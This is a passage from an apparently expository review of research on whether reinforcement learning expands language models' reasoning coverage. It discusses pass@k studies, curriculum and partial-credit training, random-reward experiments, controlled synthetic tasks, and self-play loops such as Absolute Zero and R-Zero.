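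Here η is the learning rate and A(v) is the advantage of option v, in a slightly simplified form of the paper's equation. Two correct options have the same advantage, but π(v) still multiplies the update, so an option that the model chooses 40% of the time gets an update 100 times as large as one it chooses 0.4% of the time. The common option becomes more common, while the rare one may become rarer despite being correct.

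Yao and colleagues expect that in long runs, coverage will shrink early in training and expand later. Once the model is almost certain to produce the common solution, that solution's probability can rise little further, and a better one that turns up occasionally can start to become more likely.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found almost the opposite order. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 passes, with eight attempts at each problem. The model's gains on problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts came mostly in the early passes, but it kept losing the ability to solve other problems throughout training. Between passes 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

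They attribute this to spending most of the training on problems where more practice can't improve coverage. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably near 12.5%, and 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success. Further practice can't raise pass@256 on that problem, but it can make the solutions less varied.

Chen and colleagues then tried updating the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO learns nothing from such problems, so they gave every wrong attempt a score of −1, which made the model less likely to repeat it. Coverage rose above the base model's on the harder tests, even though the model had no successes to imitate. A gentler version, which also learned a little from problems solved once or twice, reached a pass@256 of 63.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO. The gain over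 the base model was three problems out of 30. On the three other tests, the method roughly matched the base model's coverage and kept most of GRPO's gain in pass@1. These results are good evidence that RL need not reduce coverage, though they only weakly support the claim that it adds much.

### Longer training, harder problems and tools

The most direct reply to Yue and colleagues was that the models they tested had not trained for long enough. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5B model, already distilled from R1, for an unusually long time. They used GRPO with several additions to keep the model's attempts varied, including periodic resets of the reference model. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the ProRL team reported that coverage kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems but levelled off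 on others.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the ProRL models question by question, making 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. Four ProRL authors, including Liu, also worked on this study. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but never solved 175 that the starting model did. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. All the 7B and 14B models compared in the study also lost more questions than they gained, though by smaller margins.

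Wu and colleagues also followed a separate RL run over 300 steps. On Olympiad problems, the number of questions gained fell from 13 to 5 between steps 30 and 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. On two other tests, coverage rose at first but ended below its starting point. So more training alone doesn't reliably widen coverage. The recovery that Yao and colleagues expected did not appear, although the run may have been too short.

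Changing the training problems has produced larger gains. In June 2026, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, described a curriculum that moves with the model. It has three steps, which they repeated three times:

1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, and the first success determines the problem's difficulty.
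2. A stronger model writes solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model can solve. Ten are problems that it solves only after many attempts, and ten are problems that it failed 256 times. The model learns to imitate these solutions.
3. The model practises with GRPO on a range of problems weighted toward that limit, but with enough easier ones to produce some successes.

Across five models and three mathematics tests, curriculum training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts. That would have left 312 unsolved, but the total was 350, so the trained models must have lost 38 problems that the starting models could solve. The balance of gains and losses was still far better than ProRL's.

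This doesn't show what RL can do alone, because the teacher's solutions supplied the first examples of success. Some of the gain may also come from how the models were tested. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH500 problems in one attempt, but *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 76% for the base version of that model. A model that scores so far below its ability can gain a lot just by learning to finish its answers in the expected form.

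Tasks that require several actions may leave more room for RL. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to answer questions with a search tool. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model must first look up the director and then search for that person. Given 64 attempts per question, with up to five searches in each, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the original solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the original missed, and failed one that the original solved. If the two models were equally capable, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time.

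The comparison with imitation gives firmer evidence. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert searches for the same 200 training questions solved only 73. RL solved nine questions that imitation didn't, and imitation solved one that RL didn't. Yue and colleagues found the reverse for distillation, which shows how much the results of imitation depend on the examples. Yue and colleagues used many long solutions from a strong reasoning model, while Zhai and colleagues used a small set of constructed searches.

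*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that RL widened coverage on zebra puzzles, in which a solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. The paper suggests that pretraining covers such puzzles less thoroughly than mathematics and code. This result and ProRL's gains outside mathematics make it likely that RL adds the most coverage where pretraining taught the model least. The paper also cautions that pass@k depends heavily on how randomly the model picks tokens, and reports that its RL-trained 32B model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME at every number of attempts.

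### Whether a rare success counts as an ability

Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible solution some probability, however tiny, so in that sense no training can add a new one. The claim that RL adds nothing new can therefore be tested only against a threshold success rate, which pass@k sets at roughly 1 in k. If a model fails a problem in all of 8,192 attempts, one can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 0.04%, but not that it is zero. Problems close to the threshold can also cross it by chance. A model with a true success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts. Some problems will therefore look newly solvable even if training has changed nothing. Chance produces losses in the same way, so comparing gains with losses is more informative than looking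 at either number alone.

Critics of this research also object that an ability is not usable if the model needs thousands of attempts to show it. For example, Wu and colleagues report that on a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the model solved 12% in one attempt before ProRL training and 96% after it. With 2,048 attempts, it solved every puzzle both before and after training. RL added nothing here on the coverage measure, but it made the model much more useful to anyone who wants a puzzle solved.

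How much that difference matters depends on whether someone can recognize the right answer. A program can check a colouring almost instantly, so the weaker model would still be useful, though it would need at least eight attempts per puzzle on average. Without a checker, one right answer among a thousand is no use. Voting doesn't help unless the right answer is the most common one.

Coverage still matters for training, because a model that has gained reliability by losing variety produces fewer rare successes for the next round of RL to reward. That would limit the steady improvement that Patel's Believer described. It makes sense to treat reliability and coverage as separate abilities, since RL has greatly improved reliability, while ordinary versions of it have usually reduced coverage slightly.

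RL also often improves performance on problems the base model could already solve some of the time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school math problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterward when it always chose the most likely token. With random sampling, the base model solved 23.5% of them in one attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. In another experiment, a short training run mainly taught the model to put its answers in the required format, but 2,000 more steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when formatting was ignored.

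### Reasoning habits that base models already have

The base model caught its own negative number, which suggests that self-checking can come from pretraining. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether four such habits determine how much a model gains from RL. The habits were checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backward from the target.

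The researchers trained two 3B models, one Qwen and one Llama, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores and had the same RL training, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Qwen had shown all four habits more often before RL, and its scores improved as it began to check its work and change approach more often.

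A difference between two model families could have many causes, so Gandhi and colleagues changed the habits directly. Before RL, they trained Llama to imitate Countdown solutions that displayed them. Llama then improved during RL about as much as Qwen, or more. Training on examples of the same length filled with meaningless text left Llama at 30% to 35%, so extra tokens can't explain the gain. Surprisingly, examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

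RL then strengthened the habits that helped and weakened the others. When the examples included all four habits, checking and changing approach became more common, while setting intermediate goals and working backward became less common. Llama also caught up with Qwen after further pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for these habits. On this evidence, RL is good at strengthening useful habits that a model already shows, but slow to create new ones. The experiment used small models, one game and only 250 training steps, so a longer run might produce the habits unaided.

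### Rewards that carry no information

If RL mostly brings out existing habits, it might work even with a poor grader. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable graders, describes a test in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards given at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

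Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from the model, the prompt or the algorithm. *Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations:

- **Clipping.** GRPO limits how much credit an update can give, usually token by token. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.02 stops earning credit at 0.024, while one at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Even random rewards may therefore favor what the model already tends to do. For this Qwen model, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps it on these problems.
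- **Memorized problems.** Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new test that could not have been in the pretraining text, only correct rewards gave steady gains.
- **Model strength.** Other researchers argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter and report gains in strong models outside the Qwen family.

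The prompt may also explain part of the gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the Qwen base model does much worse when its prompt uses the official chat format. Its starting score therefore probably understated its ability, and some of the gain came from adapting to the prompt format. The version already trained to follow instructions gained very little. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's output is.

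*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using this oddity to estimate how much dormant ability a model has. It trains models on strings of random tokens with coin-toss rewards, so neither the problem nor the reward contains any mathematics, and treats the resulting gain as the estimate. In OLMo, Qwen and Llama models, the results depended sharply on whether a sentence asking for a worked solution came before the random tokens.

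These findings weaken some of the evidence on both sides. A Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 may have little to do with what it learned from the reward. Memorized problems could also inflate the base model's coverage, since a model that has seen an answer will probably produce it at least once in 256 attempts. Many of the studies described above used Qwen models, so their results on AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen2.5's release, deserve more weight than their results on MATH-500.

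### A few hundred decisions

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues traced the gain from RL to particular tokens. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by GRPO, on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then changed how the base model wrote its answers, without changing its weights, and measured how much of the 9.3-point gain each change recovered:

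| How the base model writes | pass@1 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 10.0% | 0% |
| Starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Starting with "Alright", and taking its own top choice wherever the two models' top choices differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Taking the trained model's top choice wherever the two differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| With "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | Below zero |

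The two models disagreed about the most likely token at only about 4% of positions, and the base model wrote everything else. That is still about 250 tokens in an average response, and each one affects all the text that follows. Responses became nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Opening with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered about a third of the gain by itself, but the later choices contributed more.

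In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Wait". The trained model wrote "Wait" far more often than the base model, 5.7 times per response compared with 0.3. But when the base model was forced to write it at places where the trained model often did, its accuracy fell by more than half. This casts further doubt on counting such words as a measure of reflection, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero.

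Zhang and colleagues also tested the most literal form of sharpening, power sampling, which picks complete responses in proportion to their probability under the base model raised to a power, in this case the fourth. If a model had only two possible responses, a right one with a probability of 40% and a wrong one with 60%, the right one would fall to about 16%. If the right one started at 60%, it would rise to about 84%. The method therefore helps only where the model already tends to be right. It added 2.4 points on MATH-500, where RL added 13.3, and gave no consistent gain on AIME. On hard problems, then, RL can't just be exaggerating the base model's preferences, and must be using the grader to change some of them.

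The combined system also kept more variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the AIME problems, and the combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is unlikely to be due to chance, though its lead over the base model could be. The choices that RL teaches can therefore help on problems the trained model no longer solves.

These results do not show that the base model already had the whole ability. The combination runs both models at every step, and the trained model supplies the decisions that the base model would not make. These corrections affect only one word in 25, but the base model does not solve the problems without them.

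Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) that reasoning models mainly learn when to use skills that their base models already have. The experiment fits that description fairly well. There is little sign in the results that RL taught the model new kinds of steps. But if knowing when to check a result or drop an approach counts as a new ability, RL did add one, and it is close to the "outer loop" that Aschenbrenner wanted. Zhang and colleagues propose a direct test, which they have not run. It would keep only the trained model's pauses, in the same places, and compare the result with a rule that pauses equally often.

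## Experiments in which the pretraining data is fully known

If a Qwen model fails a problem before RL and solves it afterward, it may have worked out the method during RL or seen it on a web page during pretraining. Outsiders can't check because they don't have the pretraining text. Some researchers have therefore invented tasks and generated the training examples themselves. In the strictest experiments, they pretrain a small model from scratch on these examples. In others, they teach invented functions or puzzles to an existing model, which controls what the model knows about the task but not the general habits it learned in earlier training.

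In these experiments, RL produced new abilities mostly when the model already knew the individual steps, the practice problems were at the edge of its ability, and the model could earn the reward only by combining the steps.

### Generating problems from a graph

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled every stage of training. Each problem begins as a graph of quantities whose links show which quantities are needed to calculate others. The number of links gives the number of arithmetic operations, which sets the difficulty. A template then turns the graph into a story about a zoo, a film festival or a group of schools.

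One of the school problems, slightly simplified, goes like this. Westhaven has 3 high schools, 3 elementary schools and 2 medical schools. Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools in total, and Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford. Evervale has 22 schools in total, with two more elementary schools than high schools. How many high schools does Evervale have? Westhaven has 8 schools, so Brightford has 8 medical schools and Evervale has 16. If Evervale has x high schools, then x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, so x is 2.

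This design lets the researchers make a problem harder by adding operations, or move it to an unfamiliar setting by changing the template. It also lets software convert the model's solution back into a graph and count it as correct only if every step and the final answer are right, so lucky guesses can't inflate pass@k.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained a model with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, it solved nearly all new problems of that length. It solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20.

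### Practising at the edge of ability

They then trained copies of this model with GRPO, using 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. On problems of the length used in pretraining, every copy improved at pass@1 but none improved at pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found with public models. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any the model had trained on. The largest gain Zhang, Neubig and Yue reported was 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much easier or much harder.

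They call the productive range the model's "edge of competence". They recommend choosing problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves at least once in many attempts, and retesting as the model improves. This fits GRPO, in which the model learns only from groups of attempts with mixed results.

The result only partly explains the findings of Yue and colleagues. Coverage can't rise much when it is already close to 100%, but RL also reduced it on AIME, where their base model had left problems unsolved. Room for improvement is evidently not enough if the practice problems don't help the model learn to solve more.

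In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a similar effect in an existing 1.5B Qwen model. They used examples of two to five steps to teach it an invented arithmetic in which symbols replace the numbers 0 to 10. In some problems, the model had to find the starting number of a calculation from its result. A model that had learned to work backward solved 38.9% of these problems when they had six to nine steps. More practice on problems with two to five steps lowered this to 25.6%, while practice on problems with six to nine steps raised it to 96.0%.

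Models can still need easy problems to start learning. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analysed a task in which the model sees the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order and must find the end of the chain that contains a given point. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer, rewarded only for the right answer, learns to follow the chain link by link if enough training examples start near the end. It then also succeeds from more distant starting points. If examples that start near the end become vanishingly rare, even exponentially long training leaves the model almost unchanged.

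### Getting started when every attempt fails

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to start reinforcement learning when the model never succeeds. Their DELTA benchmark contains families of programming puzzles, some based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game. In one family, the model designs a factory that reads a robot's coloured tape and accepts the robot only if the tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. They invented the language for describing factories, so no model could have seen programs in it before. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

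GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a factory handled correctly. Scores rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one attempt in 10,000 fully correct. But when they switched a model warmed up this way back to the all-or-nothing reward, it eventually learned the task. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded (at most seven of the 768 in each step). Then the success rate suddenly climbed, and the final model solved the whole test set.

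This is strong evidence that RL can make a model reliable at problems it practically never solved before. It doesn't show that RL can do so from right-or-wrong feedback alone, since partial credit gave the model information about failed attempts. The model also started with relevant knowledge, since it could already program and the prompt explained the new language.

Partial credit also failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never produced a complete solution. For the original family, practice on some intermediate puzzles could replace partial credit. Practice on recognizing repeated colour patterns led to near-complete mastery, while practice on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary digits did not. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to which problems will help.

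### What pretraining has to supply

In a second experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested how much pretraining a model needs in a new setting before RL can help there. The pretraining data included problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in another. RL then used problems from both settings equally, with up to 20 operations.

RL failed to transfer the model's skill to the second setting when that setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data. With 1%, the skill transferred even for problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. The model's correct solutions to short problems mostly followed structures it had learned in the familiar setting, but it produced new structures more often on longer problems.

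Mid-training, which is imitation between pretraining and RL, also helped. With total compute fixed, adding mid-training on solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. The hardest problems benefited most when RL received most of the compute, while pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations was highest when RL received a smaller share. Because the graph provides the correct steps, Zhang, Neubig and Yue could also reward those steps directly, which raised pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4–5%.

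Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found that the order in which a model sees the steps also matters. Their task uses rules that replace a string of letters with a single letter. With the rules ae → c and bc → a, for example, the model can reduce bae to bc and then to a. During pretraining, it saw only steps that apply one rule, forward or in reverse. During RL, it had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed this limit, so the model needed shortcuts such as going directly from bae to a.

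The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps and only later relied on shortcuts, many of which it reused across problems. A model trained to imitate its own correct solutions also tried shortcuts, but more of them broke the rules. Imitation trains the model to copy everything in a solution that happens to end correctly, whereas GRPO also discourages whatever is more common in failures.

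RL rarely found these shortcuts if pretraining had seldom shown several reductions in a row. This held even when the model knew each rule separately and reductions made up the same share of the pretraining data.

The hard problems are hard because of the 256-token limit, and with more room the base model might have solved some of them one rule at a time. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that RL created a shorter method than that it solved problems otherwise out of reach. Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits under a similar limit. After RL, the model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the step-by-step method, using 16 attempts per problem. Before RL, it rarely solved them even with 1,024 attempts each. The trained model also used one kind of shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required, and applied it correctly in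 seven of nine cases.

In an arithmetic experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, RL did not teach a model a method it had not already seen. A model that had seen only forward reasoning still scored about 11% on problems that called for working backward. A model that had seen both forward and backward reasoning learned which to use, and its overall score rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical data. In those models, however, RL strengthened one pattern from the mixture and suppressed the others.

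### Learning to chain known functions

A model that knows two functions may still be unable to apply one to the output of the other. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with 25 functions that change strings of letters. One, func_16, removes adjacent repeats, so it turns "hello" into "helo". Another adds a string's mirror image to the end, so it turns "hello" into "helloolleh". The model must also apply the functions in the right order, because func_16 followed by the mirror function turns "hello" into "helooleh", while the opposite order gives "heloleh".

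The researchers began with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and first showed it the functions' definitions. They kept its correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and trained it on the result, so that it had to remember what each name meant. In the second stage, it saw only the names. They tested it on chains of functions that it had not practised chaining:

| Second stage of training | Chains of two | Chains of three |
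|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to chains of two | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on chains of two | 64% | 27% |

After RL on single functions, the model applied a single function correctly about 90% of the time. Applying two in succession with the same reliability would have solved about 81% of chains of two, but the model lacked the habit of chaining functions. Most of its errors on chains of three came from ignoring the chain or misreading its structure. After RL on chains of two, it no longer ignored the chain, and most of its remaining errors were in applying individual functions.

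The gain also carried over to chains of four, where accuracy rose from 1% to about 15%. On chains of five, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had usually found. In a model that already knew the basic operations, chaining practice even raised the success rate on the arithmetic game Countdown with three numbers, from about 17% to 35%. A model without that preparation failed completely.

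Other experiments also indicate that models learn to combine skills only when the reward requires it. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that practised two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each but mostly failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared practice on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, with practice on sequences of operations. Across three model families, practice on sequences generally helped with both, while practice on single operations helped little with sequences.

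It is less clear whether RL can teach chaining to a model whose earlier training included no examples of it. Llama's pretraining text is unknown and almost certainly includes code with one function inside another, so Yuan and colleagues may have strengthened an ability it already had. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that RL on problems with three to five linked parts worked only if earlier training had included two-part examples. The length of the chains at the start of RL may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues began with chains of two, which their model could often solve given enough attempts, while starting with longer chains may have produced too few successes. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, RL alone scored below 3%. Training first on composed examples raised the score to about 40%, and RL then raised it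 to about 50%.

### What small models and artificial tasks leave open

The exact thresholds probably apply only to these set-ups. One percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, but 1% of the text used to train Llama 3 would be 150 billion. It is unclear from the experiment whether a model needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples, and a much larger model might need fewer examples.

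These tasks also come already divided into steps. In mathematics or law, much of the difficulty is working out which ideas are relevant, and nobody has a complete list of the parts a model must know. Sun and colleagues saw a related limit when they trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model combined separately practised features, such as moving containers and gravity, in 60–70% of new cases, but its success rate stayed near zero on problems with unusual starting conditions that called for a different kind of solution.

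Some results extend to more realistic problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked existing problems with checkable answers, so that solving each one required the answer to the one before. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4B model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30B model. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), training on questions about fictional worlds improved answers to real questions that require combining several facts, even though the fictional facts were no use in answering them. Both papers used models already trained on a great deal of ordinary text, so they show that the additional training helps but not where the ability came from.

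## Self-play experiments in which models write their own problems

In the controlled experiments, researchers had to supply practice problems at the edge of the model's ability, whereas a Go program gets a well-matched opponent by playing itself. Since 2025, several groups have tried to give language models the same advantage by using RL to train both a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which answers them. If self-play worked as well for language models as it does in Go, they would never run out of problems of the right difficulty.

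### The Absolute Zero loop

The best-known version appeared in May 2025. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, made every problem out of a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 3, the input is 5, and the output is 13. There are three kinds of task:

- Deduction: the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
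- Abduction: the solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that would produce it. Any input that works counts as correct.
- Induction: the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python then tests it on other inputs.

One model plays both roles, and a round goes like this:

1. As proposer, the model sees a few problems from earlier rounds and an instruction to write something different. It writes a program and an input. (For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.)
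2. Python runs the program twice. The software discards the problem if the program fails, uses a banned package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise Python's output completes the problem, so the proposer never has to supply the answer.
3. As solver, the model attempts the problem, and Python checks the result.
4. The solver earns 1 for a right answer and loses points for a wrong or badly formatted one. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds.
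5. An RL update adjusts the shared weights. It compares each reward only with others for the same role and kind of task.

The loop began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

### Rewarding the proposer

In August 2025, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, described a similar loop for mathematics problems written in words. It uses two separate copies of the model, one for each role. No interpreter can check the answers, so the solver answers each problem ten times and the software treats the most common answer as correct. If p is the share of attempts that count as correct, the two proposer rewards are

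Absolute Zero: reward = 1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

R-Zero: reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

| Share counted as correct | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favoring moderate difficulty, although the formula gives the highest reward for problems that the solver rarely solves. Their description is more accurate than it appears from the table, because the software has to estimate the success rate p from a few attempts. A problem with a true success rate of 10% produces no success in eight attempts about 43% of the time, and the proposer then receives no reward. Its average reward is 0.47 for such a problem and 0.50 for one with a 50% success rate. With eight attempts, the average reward is highest at a success rate of about 26%.

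R-Zero's p measures agreement, which can differ greatly from correctness. If nine of the ten answers share a mistake and the tenth is right, p is 90%. The proposer also loses points for problems that resemble others in the same batch, and the solver trains only on problems where three to seven of the ten answers agree.

### Gains compared with human-written problems

Absolute Zero improved larger models more. The average scores of Qwen2.5-Coder models on programming and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The 7B model's average in mathematics rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though the self-play used only programming tasks.

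R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 49.9% in three rounds, and the 8B version's from 48.6% to 53.7%. Two models derived from Llama gained between two and three points. The 4B Qwen model did not improve on AIME 2025, scoring 10.3% before training and 9.6% afterward.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gave a 3B Qwen model only a prompt naming a topic. In arithmetic and algebra, the most common of four answers was treated as correct. In programming, the model that wrote each problem also wrote five tests for it. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication, from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations, and, for a programming version of the model, from 32.0% to 39.1% on competition programming. These are the best test scores reached during 100 training steps, so they somewhat overstate the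 gains. Rewarding only the correct answer format raised the linear equations score to 55.3%, so most of that gain may not reflect better algebra.

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes general requests as the proposer and responds to them as the solver. A separate reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, scores the responses. Training rewards the solver for higher scores and the proposer for writing harder requests that lower them.

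Three of the four papers allow a comparison with RL on human-written problems from the same starting model:

| Loop and starting model | Before | Own problems | Human-written problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 46.3 and 48.6 (two projects) |
| Absolute Zero, Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| Language Self-Play, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | About 33 | 40.6 | 40.9 |

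The first three rows give average test scores. The last gives how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. The starting model wins about a third of comparisons with itself because ties count separately. Models that wrote their own problems gained nearly as much as those that practised on human-written ones, and the 7B Qwen programming model scored 50.4, higher than every model Zhao and colleagues compared it with. The two sources can also complement each other, as training on labelled problems after R-Zero gave a score 2.35 points higher than training on labelled problems alone.

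It is less clear that the proposer needs training. In Absolute Zero, training only the solver gave an average of 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full loop. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the experiment with three runs of the full loop and one that trained only the solver. Training the proposer added 1.9 points in programming but nothing in mathematics, where the averages were 47.7% with it and 48.0% without. With R-Zero's 8B model, problems from an untrained proposer produced about two-thirds of the gain. Much of the benefit therefore comes from practising on problems the model can already write.

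### What "zero data" leaves out

Both roles depend heavily on pretraining. The Absolute Zero proposer can write working Python from the start, and R-Zero's prompt asks for a new competition problem, which makes sense only to a model trained on many such problems. Language Self-Play and Self-Questioning Language Models start from models already trained to follow instructions, and Language Self-Play also relies on an outside reward model. Chen and colleagues also had to adjust their prompts by hand. "Zero data" therefore means that nobody supplies practice problems. The models still start from pretraining, unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, which started untrained.

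The differences in gains between models also suggest that self-play draws on skills learned in pretraining, as RL on human-written problems often does. Absolute Zero added only 3.2 points to Llama 3.1 8B, far less than it added to the Qwen models. A Qwen model specialized in programming started behind the general version in mathematics but finished slightly ahead.

### Problems that grow alike or make no sense

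R-Zero's 4B model got worse after its third round, falling from 49.1% to 46.5% in one set of runs, and smaller models peaked earlier. Later studies examined the problems the proposer wrote.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) used a language-processing model to sort problems by meaning into 128 groups. After R-Zero training, the number of groups covered fell from the base model's 89 to 65, and the share of problems in the ten largest groups rose from 61.2% to 79.5%. One group contained 951 problems, almost all about finding the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another. In one example, xⁿ + xⁿ⁻¹ + … + x + 1 has to be divisible by x³ + x² + x + 1, and the answer is 3 because the two polynomials are then identical.

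R-Zero penalizes repeated problems, but it detects repetition only through similar wording. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero's method split the most common type into 22 clusters. Because the penalty is proportional to the size of a problem's cluster, if the 22 were equally large, each problem would receive only about 1/22 of the penalty it would receive if the whole type were one cluster.

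Many of the problems also omitted a necessary condition or contained a contradiction. Li and colleagues had a stronger model check 200 problems from each round, and the share of valid ones fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Huang and colleagues had expected their difficulty filter to remove flawed problems, but only 27.6% of the problems that passed it in the fifth round were valid. The filter keeps problems to which the solver gives differing answers, and an ambiguous problem produces differing answers without being a useful challenge.

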